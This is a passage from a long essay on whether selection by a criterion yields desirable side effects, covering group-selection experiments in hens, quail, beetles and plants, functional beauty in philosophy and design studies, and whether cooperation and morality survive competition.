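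The comparison also put the commercial hens at a disadvantage. According to Muir, the company was outraged that he had kept its birds in full light with untrimmed beaks. Death rates in his cages may therefore be much higher than those on farms that trimmed beaks. The Western Producer wrongly attributes an output of 91 eggs to a control group, when that was the selected line's figure in generation 2.

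### When choosing the best individuals backfires

The popular story could still be right about what would have happened. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review that Muir co-wrote, separate the effect of an animal's genes on its own performance from their effect on each companion. In a cage of n hens,

total effect = effect on herself + (n − 1) × effect on each cagemate.

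Suppose that peaceful hens in cages of nine each lay 200 eggs a year. A bully lays 10 more, but each of her eight cagemates lays two fewer, so the cage produces six fewer eggs a year in total (10 − 8 × 2 = −6).

| Bullies in the cage | Eggs per bully | Eggs per peaceful hen | Cage average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 210 | 198 | 199.3 |
| 5 | 202 | 190 | 196.7 |
| 9 | 194 | none present | 194 |

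A bully lays 12 more eggs than a peaceful hen in every mixed cage. If a breeder keeps the best hen from each cage, bullying will therefore spread until every hen lays 194 eggs. Keeping the best cages instead will move the flock towards 200 eggs per hen.

The review gives the general condition for animals whose companions are unrelated to them. Selecting the best individuals makes the next generation worse if

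σ²_D + (n − 1) × σ_DS < 0.

Here σ²_D is the genetic variance in animals' effects on themselves, and σ_DS is the covariance between those effects and their effects on each companion. The covariance is negative if animals that do well tend to harm others. In the hen example, the left-hand side is proportional to 10² − 8 × 10 × 2 = −60, so selection backfires.

Relatedness can prevent this if the breeder chooses the top hens from the whole flock instead of the best in each cage. In cages of clones, bullies live only with other bullies and lay 194 eggs, so the top hens are peaceful. In the example, the top hens switch from bullies to peaceful hens at a relatedness of 0.625, above the 0.5 of full sisters. If each bully reduced every cagemate's output by five eggs, the switch would occur at 0.25, the relatedness of half-sisters. According to the review, a limited degree of relatedness is usually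 enough.

In another article for Prosocial World, Wilson disagrees with colleagues who say that kinship explains the hen results. He points out that relatedness does not help a breeder who takes the best hen from each cage, because a bully is still the best hen in any cage where the two types live together. His argument is valid for the two-part experiment he describes, but Muir's published experiment did not compare the two breeding methods.

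The model also explains a result that some of Muir's colleagues thought impossible. In ordinary breeding theory, the average can rise in the next generation by at most the amount by which the selected parents exceeded it. Muir says that his hens gained more than this in the first few generations. The usual calculation counts only a hen's own eggs, but her genes also affect the output of every hen that lives with her.

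Researchers have tested both kinds of selection in quail. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an experiment in which birds could feed only once a day, with limited access to the feeder. The researchers selected one line for genes that increased a bird's own weight at six weeks, and a second line for a bird's estimated total effect on weight, including the weight of its companions. Over 23 rounds of selection, the second line gained about half a gram per round. The first line gained no weight, and more of its birds were dying. The harm that birds did to each other cancelled out their individual advantages.

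Muir had seen something similar as a student. He wanted to breed flour beetles that needed less food, so he selected them for survival on very little of it. Instead, they evolved to grow faster. The fastest reached the pupal stage first and later ate the pupae of slower beetles.

Farm breeding does not usually fail this way. Ellen and colleagues note that breeders have greatly improved growth in chickens and pigs, and egg numbers in hens, by selecting individuals. Selecting individuals backfires when animals can gain a lot at one another's expense, as when they share a cage or a feeder. Muir argues that pig breeders underestimated this problem because a pig's effect on one companion looks small, but in a group of 16 it applies to 15 companions. The effect on each companion probably shrinks as groups get larger, though, so multiplying by 15 may exaggerate the total effect.

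Breeders can also select directly against the unwanted behaviour. The review cites a project that selected hens by how often they pecked others' feathers, and pecking fell significantly within three generations. But watching each bird takes too much time for commercial use, and it misses inherited differences in how likely a hen is to be pecked. Scoring the whole cage captures both traits, and breeders don't need to specify which behaviours matter.

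### Plants and mixed colonies

Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, describes his 1985 experiment on thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study. He deliberately combined selection of groups with selection of individuals in every possible direction, which neither Wade nor Muir did.

Each treatment had nine populations of 16 plants, grown close together on sterile agar jelly. Goodnight kept three of the nine populations, choosing those with the largest average leaf area, those with the smallest, or three at random. He then chose eight parents within each, again by large leaves, small leaves or chance. Each chosen population founded three new ones, and each parent contributed two offspring to each new population, restoring nine populations of 16. The three rules for choosing populations and three for choosing parents gave nine combinations.

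Selecting whole populations of plants changed leaf area as intended, but selecting individual plants did not. The two sources differ on the result of individual selection. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that choosing the plants with the largest leaves produced plants with smaller ones, whereas Ellen and colleagues say that leaf area did not respond. Competition between neighbours could explain either result. A plant may have large leaves partly because it takes light or nutrients from the plants around it, and its offspring will then do the same to one another.

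*Experimental studies of group selection* also reports that when researchers bred from beetles that tended to leave their colony, the next generations left less often. Beetles may leave because others make life in the colony difficult, in which case breeding only from those that leave would exclude the beetles that drove them out.

Goodnight found more direct evidence that relationships can evolve, as well as individual traits. He kept two species of flour beetle in mixed colonies and selected whole colonies for the population size of one species or for how many of its members left. Both traits responded in both species. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. When he then paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in leaving returned, but those in population size did not. The change in population size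 therefore depended on both species having evolved together, and he could not have produced it by picking the best beetles of either species.

This helps to explain why Goodnight found that groups in laboratory experiments had always responded to selection, and more strongly than the early models predicted. Those models assumed that each gene had the same effect whatever its surroundings. Most also assumed that survivors from all groups mixed before forming new ones, which breaks up combinations that work well together. Wade preserved these combinations by founding each colony from a single parent colony.

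### Blocking the cheaper route

Burying beetles raise their young on the carcass of a small animal such as a mouse. They often lay more eggs than the carcass can support, and the parents then eat some of the larvae. In an evolution experiment, researchers prevented parents from culling their young. The beetles evolved to lay smaller clutches on small carcasses.

The beetles could always have laid fewer eggs, but while parents could eat surplus larvae, laying too many did them little harm and gave them spare young in case some eggs failed to hatch. Without culling, a beetle that laid too many eggs for a small carcass left many underfed larvae. The smaller clutch probably benefited the parents' own offspring, as in Lack's explanation of birds' clutch sizes, and so required no sacrifice for the group.

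Most people would prefer a parent that lays fewer eggs to one that eats its young. The experiment suggests that selection can produce the first outcome if someone prevents the second. Nothing prevented cannibalism in Wade's colonies, so it remained a way to keep numbers low. The ways of meeting a criterion that remain open may matter as much as the criterion itself. But blocking one way is reliable only if the next easiest is acceptable, and the breeder may not know in advance which one that is.

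### From the laboratory to the wild

None of these experiments shows that natural selection favours the traits the breeder selected for. Wade could favour small colonies by counting the beetles and discarding the larger colonies. In the wild, selection would favour small groups only if they survived longer or founded more new groups than large ones, and being small is often a disadvantage.

Experimenters also control how strongly groups compete. Goodnight discarded two-thirds of his populations in each round, and no beetle or plant from a rejected group could join a surviving one. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists conditions that favour group selection, including small groups, closely related members, few migrants and the complete disappearance of failed groups. Muir was confident that his experiment would work because a breeder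 can meet such conditions and choose which birds mate.

Wilson argues in Prosocial World that critics dismiss laboratory evidence too easily, since experimenters form groups much as they might form in nature and can vary any condition that seems artificial. He cites an experiment in which he and William Swenson grew thale cress in pots of sterilised soil, adding to each six grams of living soil from a single well-blended batch. They then started one set of new pots with soil from beneath the largest plants and another with soil from beneath the smallest. The two lines diverged, even though the original pots had all begun with millions of microbes from the same batch.

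This is a good reply to the objection that large groups always start out too similar for selection to distinguish them. Small initial differences can grow as the members of a group affect one another. But an experimenter still carried the soil from successful pots to new ones.

Laboratory experiments do not always succeed either. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, selected groups of five female parasitic wasps for the number of adult offspring they produced from a standard supply of fly pupae. He expected the number to rise, as it had in similar experiments, but the ratio of males to females changed instead. Dimond notes that some biologists would call this failed group selection, while others would say that five wasps in a vial were never a group in the relevant sense. If researchers take the second view whenever selection has no effect, a list of successful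 experiments will exaggerate how reliably groups respond.

Muir says that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used group selection and saw rapid improvements in its animals' welfare. According to him, new owners then got rid of the line because its pigs could not defend themselves when farmers mixed them with other breeds. Such mixing was common, so the owners preferred aggressive animals.

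## Whether useful things tend to be beautiful

Muir never selected his hens for peacefulness, but they became more peaceful because dead hens lay no eggs. Optimists about beauty hope for a similar link between working well and looking good. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* (2001), a short note on why mathematics describes nature, quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's suggestion that perhaps "any highly evolved form is beautiful". It adds that such a form might be beautiful only to creatures that evolved under the same laws. If Kelly is right, Yudkowsky's premise that nothing links an optimiser's ranking to the human one is false, at least for beauty.

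### From dung baskets to cheetahs

In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates says that a dung basket that suits its purpose is beautiful and a golden shield that doesn't is ugly. He says the same body can be beautiful for running and ugly for wrestling. His ideal house has a high south side to let in the winter sun and a low north side to keep out cold winds. He thinks paintings and decorations take away more pleasure than they give.

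If "beautiful" means "well suited to its purpose", useful things are beautiful by definition. Later writers made claims about what people enjoy, which evidence could disprove. Hume, in *Of beauty and deformity*, defines beauty as an arrangement of parts that gives pleasure, and says that much of the beauty of animals and objects comes from the idea of their usefulness. For example, he says a pillar should be narrower at the top than at the base because that shape suggests security. But the pleasure comes from the pillar looking safe, and a top-heavy steel column might be just as safe and still make people uneasy.

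In *The theory of moral sentiments*, Smith agrees that a convenient house pleases people who see it. But he notices that people often care more about how neatly a thing serves its purpose than about the purpose. A man who is fussy about watches sells one that loses two minutes a day and pays fifty guineas for a better one, but may be no more punctual than anyone else. Smith also describes a poor man's son who ruins his health to get rich because he admires the ingenious comforts of the wealthy, and learns too late how little they are worth. Rathbone (2025), in *"The poor man's son" and Adam Smith's theory of beauty*, reads the story as criticism of too narrow a view of the beauty of utility. Smith's observation also limits what an optimist can claim, because people could admire the neat design of a tool made to do harm, such as a thumbscrew.

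The main modern defence is *Functional Beauty* (2008), a book by the philosophers Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson. Ross (2009) explains, in a review of the same title, that they tie this kind of beauty to an object's *proper function*, the effect that accounts for its existence. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals to reproduce. For manufactured objects, sales take the place of reproduction. A tin opener's proper function is to open tins, because earlier tin openers sold well by doing so. Someone who knows what a cheetah's long legs are for can see that they look right for speed, and enjoy that look.

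In this theory, a thing's function is whatever effect natural selection or the market favoured. Long selection for an effect should therefore tend to produce things that look fit for their function to an informed observer. This is close to Kelly's claim, except that Parsons and Carlson treat functional beauty as only one kind of beauty.

The observer may need to know a great deal to see functional beauty. *Beautiful Functionality*, a critical essay on the book, describes two horses that look equally fit to an interested amateur. Experts rate one as a potential champion and the other as mediocre, because they have spent years riding and watching horses and can imagine how each would move. If only experts can see functional beauty, the optimist is left with the much weaker claim that people who understand how a thing works can enjoy how well it works. A parasitologist may admire the hooks on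 a tapeworm's head, but she will still give the patient a drug to kill it. Paris (2025) avoids this problem by linking functional beauty to central human values. But on that theory, an optimiser with a bad criterion would not produce functional beauty, no matter how well its products worked.

Whether an object seems beautiful can also depend on which function we assign to it. Parsons and Carlson say that open-toed shoes look ugly to anyone who considers them as shoes, because shoes are supposed to cover the toes. Leddy (2011), in his review of *Functional Beauty*, replies that the function of these shoes is to be fashionable. Wittingslow, in *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty*, objects more broadly that functional beauty is inherently plural and that Parsons and Carlson's account of function does not capture this. Someone defending the link between usefulness and beauty can count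 almost any beautiful thing as useful if they can choose its function after seeing it.

### The pig's snout

Burke, in *A philosophical enquiry into the origin of our ideas of the sublime and beautiful* (1757), thought that looking at animals was enough to refute the theory that fitness causes beauty. In the section *Fitness not the Cause of Beauty*, he writes that if the theory were true, a pig's wedge-shaped snout would be extremely beautiful because it is so well adapted to digging, and so would a pelican's pouch and a hedgehog's spines. He adds that stomachs, lungs and livers work superbly but have no beauty. Burke admired peacocks long before he considered whether they were built to fly, and he found flowers beautiful without any idea of their use. He accepted that useful parts are often beautiful, but thought people had mistaken something that accompanies beauty for its cause.

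Parsons and Carlson concede that a thing can be beautiful without being fit for any purpose. Leddy reports that they borrow Archibald Alison's reply to Burke about the pig's snout, suggesting that its fitness gives it some beauty but its other features obscure it. This may be true, but a defender could say the same about any ugly tool. A psychologist could test it by teaching half of a group how pigs dig with their snouts and then asking everyone to rate a photograph of one. If Alison was right, the half that was taught should give higher ratings.

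Burke's examples refute the view that fitness always produces beauty, but not the weaker view that fitter things tend to be more beautiful. He chose his animals to make a point, and he compared pigs' snouts with peacocks instead of with less useful snouts. Most people would probably find a healthy pig better-looking than a diseased one.

Part of the disagreement is over what "beautiful" means. Burke used "beauty" for qualities that inspire love or something like it, and classed the power of a lion as sublime. He was confident that nobody would call an elephant, a wolf or a lion beautiful, but many people now do.

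### Three reasons why useful things might please

A correlation between usefulness and beauty could have at least three explanations. They make different predictions about objects unlike anything human ancestors encountered.

One possible explanation for why useful things might tend to be beautiful is that human taste evolved to favour what was useful. Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?*, expect people to enjoy the kinds of actions and experiences that would have helped their ancestors. They mention theories of this kind about attractive partners and landscapes. Such tastes depend on cues that ancestors could perceive, and people can respond to those cues even when they no longer indicate a benefit or a danger. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of people avoiding harmless snakes as a by-product of avoiding venomous ones. If this is the whole explanation, people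 should like new objects that resemble things that were good for their ancestors, whether or not the new objects are useful. For example, small children may be drawn to brightly coloured detergent capsules because they look like sweets. By the same reasoning, a more efficient microchip should look no better than a less efficient one.

Another explanation is that selection shaped some objects to please or attract an observer. A flower that attracts a bee may produce more seeds. Burke's examples fit this explanation, since peahens choose peacocks partly by their appearance, but no animal chooses a mate by the look of its liver. If the explanation is right, a new object will be beautiful if its appearance affected its success and whoever selected it had senses and tastes like ours. Efficiency alone should make no difference. Even flowers do not fully meet these conditions, because dandelions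 have an ultraviolet pattern that many insects can see but people cannot. The explanation also does not account for the beauty of snowflakes or nebulae, which nothing selected for their looks.

The explanation that best supports the optimist is that efficient things tend to have features people like anyway, such as symmetry and economy. A fish swims straight more easily if its two sides match, but its liver can be lopsided without affecting how it swims. If so, even efficient objects that nobody has seen should tend to be beautiful. Radiolarians are single-celled sea creatures whose glassy skeletons can look like balls of lace. People admired them once microscopes made them visible, although the naturalists who drew them may have favoured the prettiest.

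An efficient solution is not always symmetrical or simple. In 2006, NASA launched small satellites carrying an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm selected for radio performance, and the antenna looks like a bent paper clip. Anyone who expects useful things to be beautiful also has to explain why people like symmetry and economy. If people evolved this liking because it helped them choose food or partners, it may be only by luck that they also find radiolarians beautiful, which would give little reason to expect the same of the next case.

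### Ornament and mate choice

A peacock's tail makes it harder to escape from predators, but it is useful by natural selection's criterion if it brings enough extra mates. Biologists disagree about whether such ornaments also indicate something useful to the females that choose them.

Charles Darwin thought that female tastes had produced many male ornaments. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, doubted this and linked ornament to health and vigour. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a mechanism that supports Wallace's side. A large ornament is a handicap that only a strong male can bear, so weak males cannot easily fake it. A female that chooses the most ornamented male may therefore get healthier offspring.

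The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher described another possibility, in which a mating preference and an ornament reinforce each other even if the ornament indicates nothing about a mate's quality. The ornithologist Richard Prum has since defended both this idea and Darwin's emphasis on taste.

Suppose 20% of the birds in a population carry a gene for long tails, which only males grow. Half the birds carry a gene for preferring long tails, which affects only females. At first, carrying one gene makes a bird no more or less likely to carry the other. Females with the preference gene always mate with long-tailed males, other females mate at random, and every female raises the same number of chicks. A chick is equally likely to inherit each gene from its mother or its father.

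1. Long-tailed males father 60% of the chicks: all those of the choosy females and a fifth of the rest. Only 20% of mothers carry the long-tail gene, so it reaches 40% of the chicks.
2. The choosy females all had long-tailed mates, so their chicks often inherit both genes. In the new generation, 62.5% of birds with the long-tail gene also carry the preference gene, compared with about 42% of the others.
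3. When these birds breed, long-tailed males father 70% of the chicks and often pass on the preference gene too. That gene rises from 50% to about 53%, even though choosy females raised no more chicks than other females.
4. If a mutation then produces an even longer tail, and choosy females like it more, the cycle can repeat with more choosy females than before.

Even if half of the long-tailed males died before breeding, the long-tail gene would rise from 20% to about 38% in the first generation. Tails can therefore keep growing until the extra deaths cancel out the extra matings. A choosy female benefits only because her sons attract other choosy females. In later models, if being choosy uses up females' time or energy, the preference tends to disappear unless mutations keep damaging the ornament.

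Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo tested the link between genes for a male trait and genes for the female preference for it in stalk-eyed flies. For 13 generations, they bred some lines from the males with the widest eye span for their body size and others from those with the narrowest. They did not select the females. In 1994, they reported that females from the wide and unselected lines preferred males with wide eye spans, while females from the narrow lines preferred males with narrow ones. Selection on the males had apparently also affected the genes for female preference.

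The experiment supports a central step in Fisher's process, but it doesn't rule out Zahavi's explanation. In other experiments, stalk-eyed flies grew narrower eye spans when they had poor food, so a wide span is also a sign of good condition.

In 2012, Zofia Prokop and colleagues combined 90 studies covering 55 species. They found that males inherit attractiveness, as Fisher's process requires. They found no association between attractiveness and traits directly tied to fitness, which counts against the idea that attractive males have better genes. However, attractiveness was associated with better physical condition and immunity, so the evidence for Zahavi's view is mixed.

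If Fisher's process explains most ornaments, some of the most beautiful things in nature are poor evidence that usefulness leads to beauty. The selection criterion would have included the taste of potential mates, which need not match human taste. Male proboscis monkeys with larger noses tend to live with more females, but few people find the noses beautiful.

### Whether better designs look better

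Researchers can test everyday devices by changing only how they look or only how they work. In 1995, Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura reported an experiment in which 252 people rated 26 layouts for a cash machine. Ratings of beauty and apparent ease of use had a correlation of 0.59. Apparent ease of use was more closely related to beauty than to the features that should make a machine easy to use.

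These people had not used the machines, so a good first impression may have raised both ratings. In 2000, Noam Tractinsky and colleagues had 132 students use a simulated cash machine, varying its appearance and how well it worked. Even after using it, students given a more attractive layout rated the machine as easier to use. How well it had worked did not significantly affect their ratings of its beauty or ease of use.

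Alexandre Tuch and colleagues got almost the opposite result in 2012. They gave each of 80 people one of four versions of an online shop, which was either attractive or unattractive and either easy or hard to use. Better looks did not make the shop seem easier to use, but people who had struggled with it rated it less attractive afterwards. The researchers suggested that frustration had lowered the ratings. The versions differed greatly in ease of use, which may explain why it mattered more than in Tractinsky's experiment.

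Attractive looks may even improve users' performance. In 2010, Andreas Sonderegger and Jürgen Sauer gave 60 teenagers one of two simulated mobile phones that had identical functions but differed in attractiveness. Those with the more attractive phone rated it easier to use and finished their tasks faster.

Most of these results show that beauty makes things seem useful, or helps people use them. The optimist's argument requires usefulness to make things seem beautiful, and only Tuch's experiment shows this clearly. Even in that experiment, the shop was supposed to help the people who rated it. No one in these experiments rated a device that was effective at working against their interests, which is the case the pessimist has in mind.

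### Beautiful theories and ugly experiments

Scientific theories are useful if they describe the world correctly, and many physicists think beauty helps identify the ones that do. The 2001 note on mathematics cites Paul Dirac's view that beauty in equations matters more than agreement with experiment. Stuart's *The Future Won't Be Pretty* cites Roger Penrose's remark that the more attractive possibility often turns out to be the true one.

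The note offers an evolutionary explanation for why beautiful mathematics fits the world. If people evolved to find the world beautiful, they will tend to study mathematics with the same kind of beauty. But human ancestors had no experience of electrons or curved space, so their tastes would be a guide to modern physics only if the laws at those scales resemble the patterns they could see.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that trust in beauty has held back fundamental physics. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find particles predicted by supersymmetry, partly because they found the theory elegant, but it had found none when she wrote. She sees no reason why the laws of nature should match human ideas of beauty. Earlier scientists also admired beautiful ideas that failed, such as Johannes Kepler's attempt to explain the spacing of the planets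 by nesting the five regular solids inside one another.

Dirac's admirers can answer that his equation led to the prediction of antimatter before anyone had observed it. Neither side can settle this by listing cases, because people remember beautiful successes better than beautiful failures. Scientists may also come to find a theory beautiful because it works, an idea Stuart attributes to the philosopher James McAllister. Taste probably also influences which ideas scientists pursue. Stuart cites a survey in which 62% of scientists said that beauty had motivated them to enter science. In a fair test, scientists would rate new hypotheses for beauty before anyone had tested them, and then count how many of the beautiful and ugly ones survived.

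Stuart considers experiments instead of theories, and asks whether a beautiful design is more likely to identify the effect of one variable on another. His main example is MELVIN, a program developed by the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues. The team had spent weeks trying to produce a complicated form of quantum entanglement between several particles. MELVIN combined optical components at random, tested the arrangements and added useful combinations to its set of tools. It eventually found a design that worked, and another algorithm removed the redundant parts so that people could understand and build it.

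The physicist Aephraim Steinberg had publicly called the experiment gorgeous. When Stuart asked him about it, he said that the part the AI designed was probably less elegant than many human designs, and he credited much of the experiment's appeal to the people who built it. He also said that, in his own work on controlling atoms, his team had designed a pulse from two smooth waves, and an optimisation program produced a messier-looking version of what seemed to be the same idea. The messier pulse worked better in simulations, and nobody knew why.

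According to Stuart, people enjoy simple, clear designs because they are easy to take in, but nothing in the programs favours designs that please people. He compares the programs' designs to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which shows that four colours are enough for any flat map. Mathematicians accept the proof, but many find it ugly because it relies on calculations that nobody can follow as a story.

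Stuart concludes that an experiment can be good without being beautiful, and that making designs more beautiful will not generally make them better. His examples establish the first conclusion but not the second. Steinberg points out that people usually find an elegant solution without a computer if they have much reason to look for it. Programs like MELVIN are therefore often left with problems that have no elegant solution, or none that anyone has found. The successful AI designs could all be ugly even if elegant designs worked better on average across science.

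Steinberg's two pulses are a better test because they address the same problem. The human and the program arrived at similar ideas, but the program then improved the result in a way that made it less elegant. Steinberg didn't know how much physicists could tidy the program's pulse before it worked less well. They could find out by smoothing it a little at a time and measuring the effect at each step.

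## Whether moral conduct pays under competition

Competition could favour kindness and honesty if other people reward them. In 1785, Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because a good reputation brings in customers. Kant thought the man acted correctly, but gave him no moral credit if he did it only for business. An optimist who says competition rewards moral conduct might mean that it favours fair prices, or that it favours shopkeepers who would charge fairly even if nobody could find out, which is much harder to support.

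### Tit for tat

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. They score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two players who each try to maximise their own score will score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

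The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied what happens when the same players meet repeatedly. He invited specialists to enter computer programs in a tournament and reported the results in 1980. Anatol Rapoport's *tit for tat*, the simplest program entered, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It also won a second tournament with 62 entries, although the entrants knew the results of the first.

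Suppose that after every round there is a chance w that the pair will meet again. Two tit-for-tat players can then each expect to score

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w).

Now a newcomer with a different strategy joins a population of tit-for-tat players. If he always defects, he scores 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). This is no better than 3/(1 − w) if w is at least 1/2. A newcomer who alternates between defecting and cooperating is harder to keep out. He scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − w²) in total. Tit for tat does at least as well as he does if

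3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 / (1 − w²).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w² gives 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. Axelrod proved that if neither of these two newcomers can gain, no other strategy can either.

| Chance of meeting again | Average rounds | Tit for tat | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

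An average of three rounds is a low requirement for neighbours or regular trading partners. But the result only shows that tit for tat can persist once it is common, which is also true of constant defection. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors scores 0 in the first round with each partner and 1 in each later round, so she earns one point less per partner than defectors earn from each other. Cooperation therefore has to start in a cluster, but the cluster can be small. When w is 0.9, tit-for-tat players outscore the surrounding defectors once about 5% of their games are with each other.

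If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average a payoff of 2.5 a round instead of 3. Another mistake may end the retaliation or lead both to defect constantly. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations that made such mistakes. Tit for tat drove out the defectors and was then replaced by a more generous version, which forgives about one defection in three with these payoffs.

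Unlimited forgiveness is less secure. Unconditional cooperators score as well as anyone in a tit-for-tat population, so their share of the population can grow by chance. When w is 0.9, a constant defector scores 14 against tit for tat but 50 against an unconditional cooperator. A defector therefore outscores everyone else once more than four-ninths of the population cooperates unconditionally.

In *Discriminating Altruisms*, the ecologist Hardin (1982) makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. He imagines God creating a species in which every animal prefers serving others to serving itself. The descendants of a less generous mutant would eventually take over, as those of the unrestrained foxes do. Hardin concludes that altruism can last only if it discriminates between recipients.

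### Choosing partners and punishing cheats

Players in Axelrod's tournaments could not leave a bad partner, but people often can. Suppose a cheat scores 5, loses his partner and then scores nothing for one round while he looks for another. He averages 2.5 a round, while partners who keep cooperating average 3. But if he can find a new victim immediately, he averages 5.

Gossip makes it harder for cheats to find new victims. Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1998 that helping strangers can spread if the chance of knowing a stranger's record exceeds what the helper loses divided by what the recipient gains. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, people need to know the records of more than a fifth of the strangers they meet.

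Some fish use both partner choice and punishment against cheats. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients, but they prefer to eat the clients' protective mucus, which harms them. The biologist Redouan Bshary and his colleagues found that clients with access to several cleaners tend to leave a cheat for another cleaner, while clients with access to only one tend to chase it. The wrasse also cheat predators, which could eat them, less often than they cheat harmless clients. Their honesty depends on what the client can do to them, so it can be explained without assuming that they have a conscience.

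People sometimes punish cheats even when they have nothing to gain. In a 2002 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 units of money. Each unit a member put into a common pot returned 0.4 units to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 units while the group gained 0.6. The researchers reshuffled the groups so that no two people met twice. Contributions fell from round to round, but rose when players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Many people paid to punish those who gave little, although strangers would benefit if those players then gave more.

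This is good evidence that punishment can support cooperation. But in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 16 cities. In some of them, people also punished those who contributed more than they did, and contributions rose much less.

Punishment can also enforce bad rules, so it can favour moral conduct only if the rules it enforces are moral. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. The other citizens kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rule, because they would otherwise be killed themselves. Everyone hates the system but obeys it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had made the point mathematically in 1992, when they argued that almost any behaviour can become stable if people punish both offenders and those who fail to punish them.

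### From paying to caring

Selection for advantageous behaviour can still produce real moral motives. Hardin describes a cricket that lets her young eat her. Her genes spread because her young carry them, but she gains nothing herself. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that human gratitude, guilt and sympathy evolved because they kept people in exchanges that benefited them over time. If so, someone who feels guilty about cheating a friend isn't secretly calculating their own advantage, even though guilt evolved because it benefited the people who felt it.

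In 1988 the economist Robert Frank gave a reason why sincerely honest people might do better than people who calculate their own advantage. Someone hiring a manager for a distant branch wants a person who will be honest when nobody is watching, and a calculating candidate would steal in that job. If employers can recognise honest people by their manner or their blushes, those people get jobs that calculating candidates cannot.

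In a 2016 experiment by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, people could check how much it would cost them to help someone before deciding whether to help. Those who helped without checking earned more trust and were in fact more trustworthy. But people checked less often when others could see them check, so some of this apparent generosity was for show. Frank's argument works only if real motives are harder to fake than to detect. If people or machines became good enough at imitating honesty, they would get the same jobs as honest people and could also steal.

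### Those who cannot repay or retaliate

In 1751, Hume imagined creatures that lived among humans and could reason, but were too weak to make anyone suffer for mistreating them. He thought people should treat them gently out of humanity, but would not owe them justice, which he based on mutual usefulness. Reciprocity also fails to protect those who cannot reward good treatment or punish bad treatment. Farm animals cannot bargain for better conditions by withholding future favours, and a conquered people may be unable to retaliate.

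Hardin gives posterity as another case. Future people have no move in the game, so w is zero and the present generation scores 5 by using up what future people will need. He points out that a person's future self is in a similar position. The farmers whose land became the American Dust Bowl each followed their short-term interest, and the soil eroded.

Reciprocity within a group can also make its members treat outsiders worse. Hardin calls loyalty between long-standing associates *cronyism*, and gives the example of Frank Serpico, a New York police officer who in 1966 began trying to reform his corrupt branch from within. After four years he took the story to a newspaper. His fellow officers regarded him as a traitor, and he was later shot in the face during a raid, in circumstances Hardin calls highly suspicious. Corrupt officers who protect one another and punish informers are good at tit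 for tat, as are companies that secretly agree to keep prices high.

Hardin argues that equal concern for everyone cannot survive competition, and is not even a good ideal. His thought experiment shows only that a species of pure altruists is unstable, whereas most people who care about strangers also protect themselves and avoid cheats. He also says that culture can change whom people care about almost without limit. People who help strangers a little may therefore survive competition for a long time, depending on how much they give up by helping and how intense the competition is.

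### What competition may strip away

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a future of intense competition. Music, jokes, sport, friendship and conversation may have helped human ancestors to reproduce, for instance by showing potential partners that they were healthy and clever. Bostrom argues that this benefit could disappear if employers or allies could inspect people's abilities directly. People would then no longer need time-consuming displays to prove their abilities, and those who skipped the displays could put the time into work or reproduction.

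Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its growth on music and grows by 2.7%. After about 1,600 years, the musical group will own only 1% of the total. Bostrom distinguishes between relative and absolute losses. The musicians are far richer than they were at the start, and they can keep playing as long as others respect their property. If the total amount of land or energy were fixed, falling to a 1% share of it would be an absolute loss.

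Bostrom also describes a worse case, in which people run copies of human minds on computers. The copies might hand over more and more of their mental tasks to specialised programs, until the economy consisted of programs trading with one another and no conscious being was left to benefit. Such programs could keep every contract and punish every cheat, so behaviour that looks moral could survive after everything that gives morality its point had disappeared.

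Alexander's 2014 essay generalises from such cases. He names the problem after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In his account, some competitors gain an advantage by giving something up, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Once everyone has done so, nobody is ahead, but what they gave up is gone. In one of his examples, the rats on an island make art. When food runs short, a sect that looks for food instead slightly outbreeds the artists, until no rat makes art.

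Another example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month.

| What the farms do | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| All use filters | $700 each |
| None use filters | $0 each |
| All but one use filters | $999 for the exception, $699 for each of the others |
| Only one uses a filter | −$299 for that farm, $1 for each of the others |

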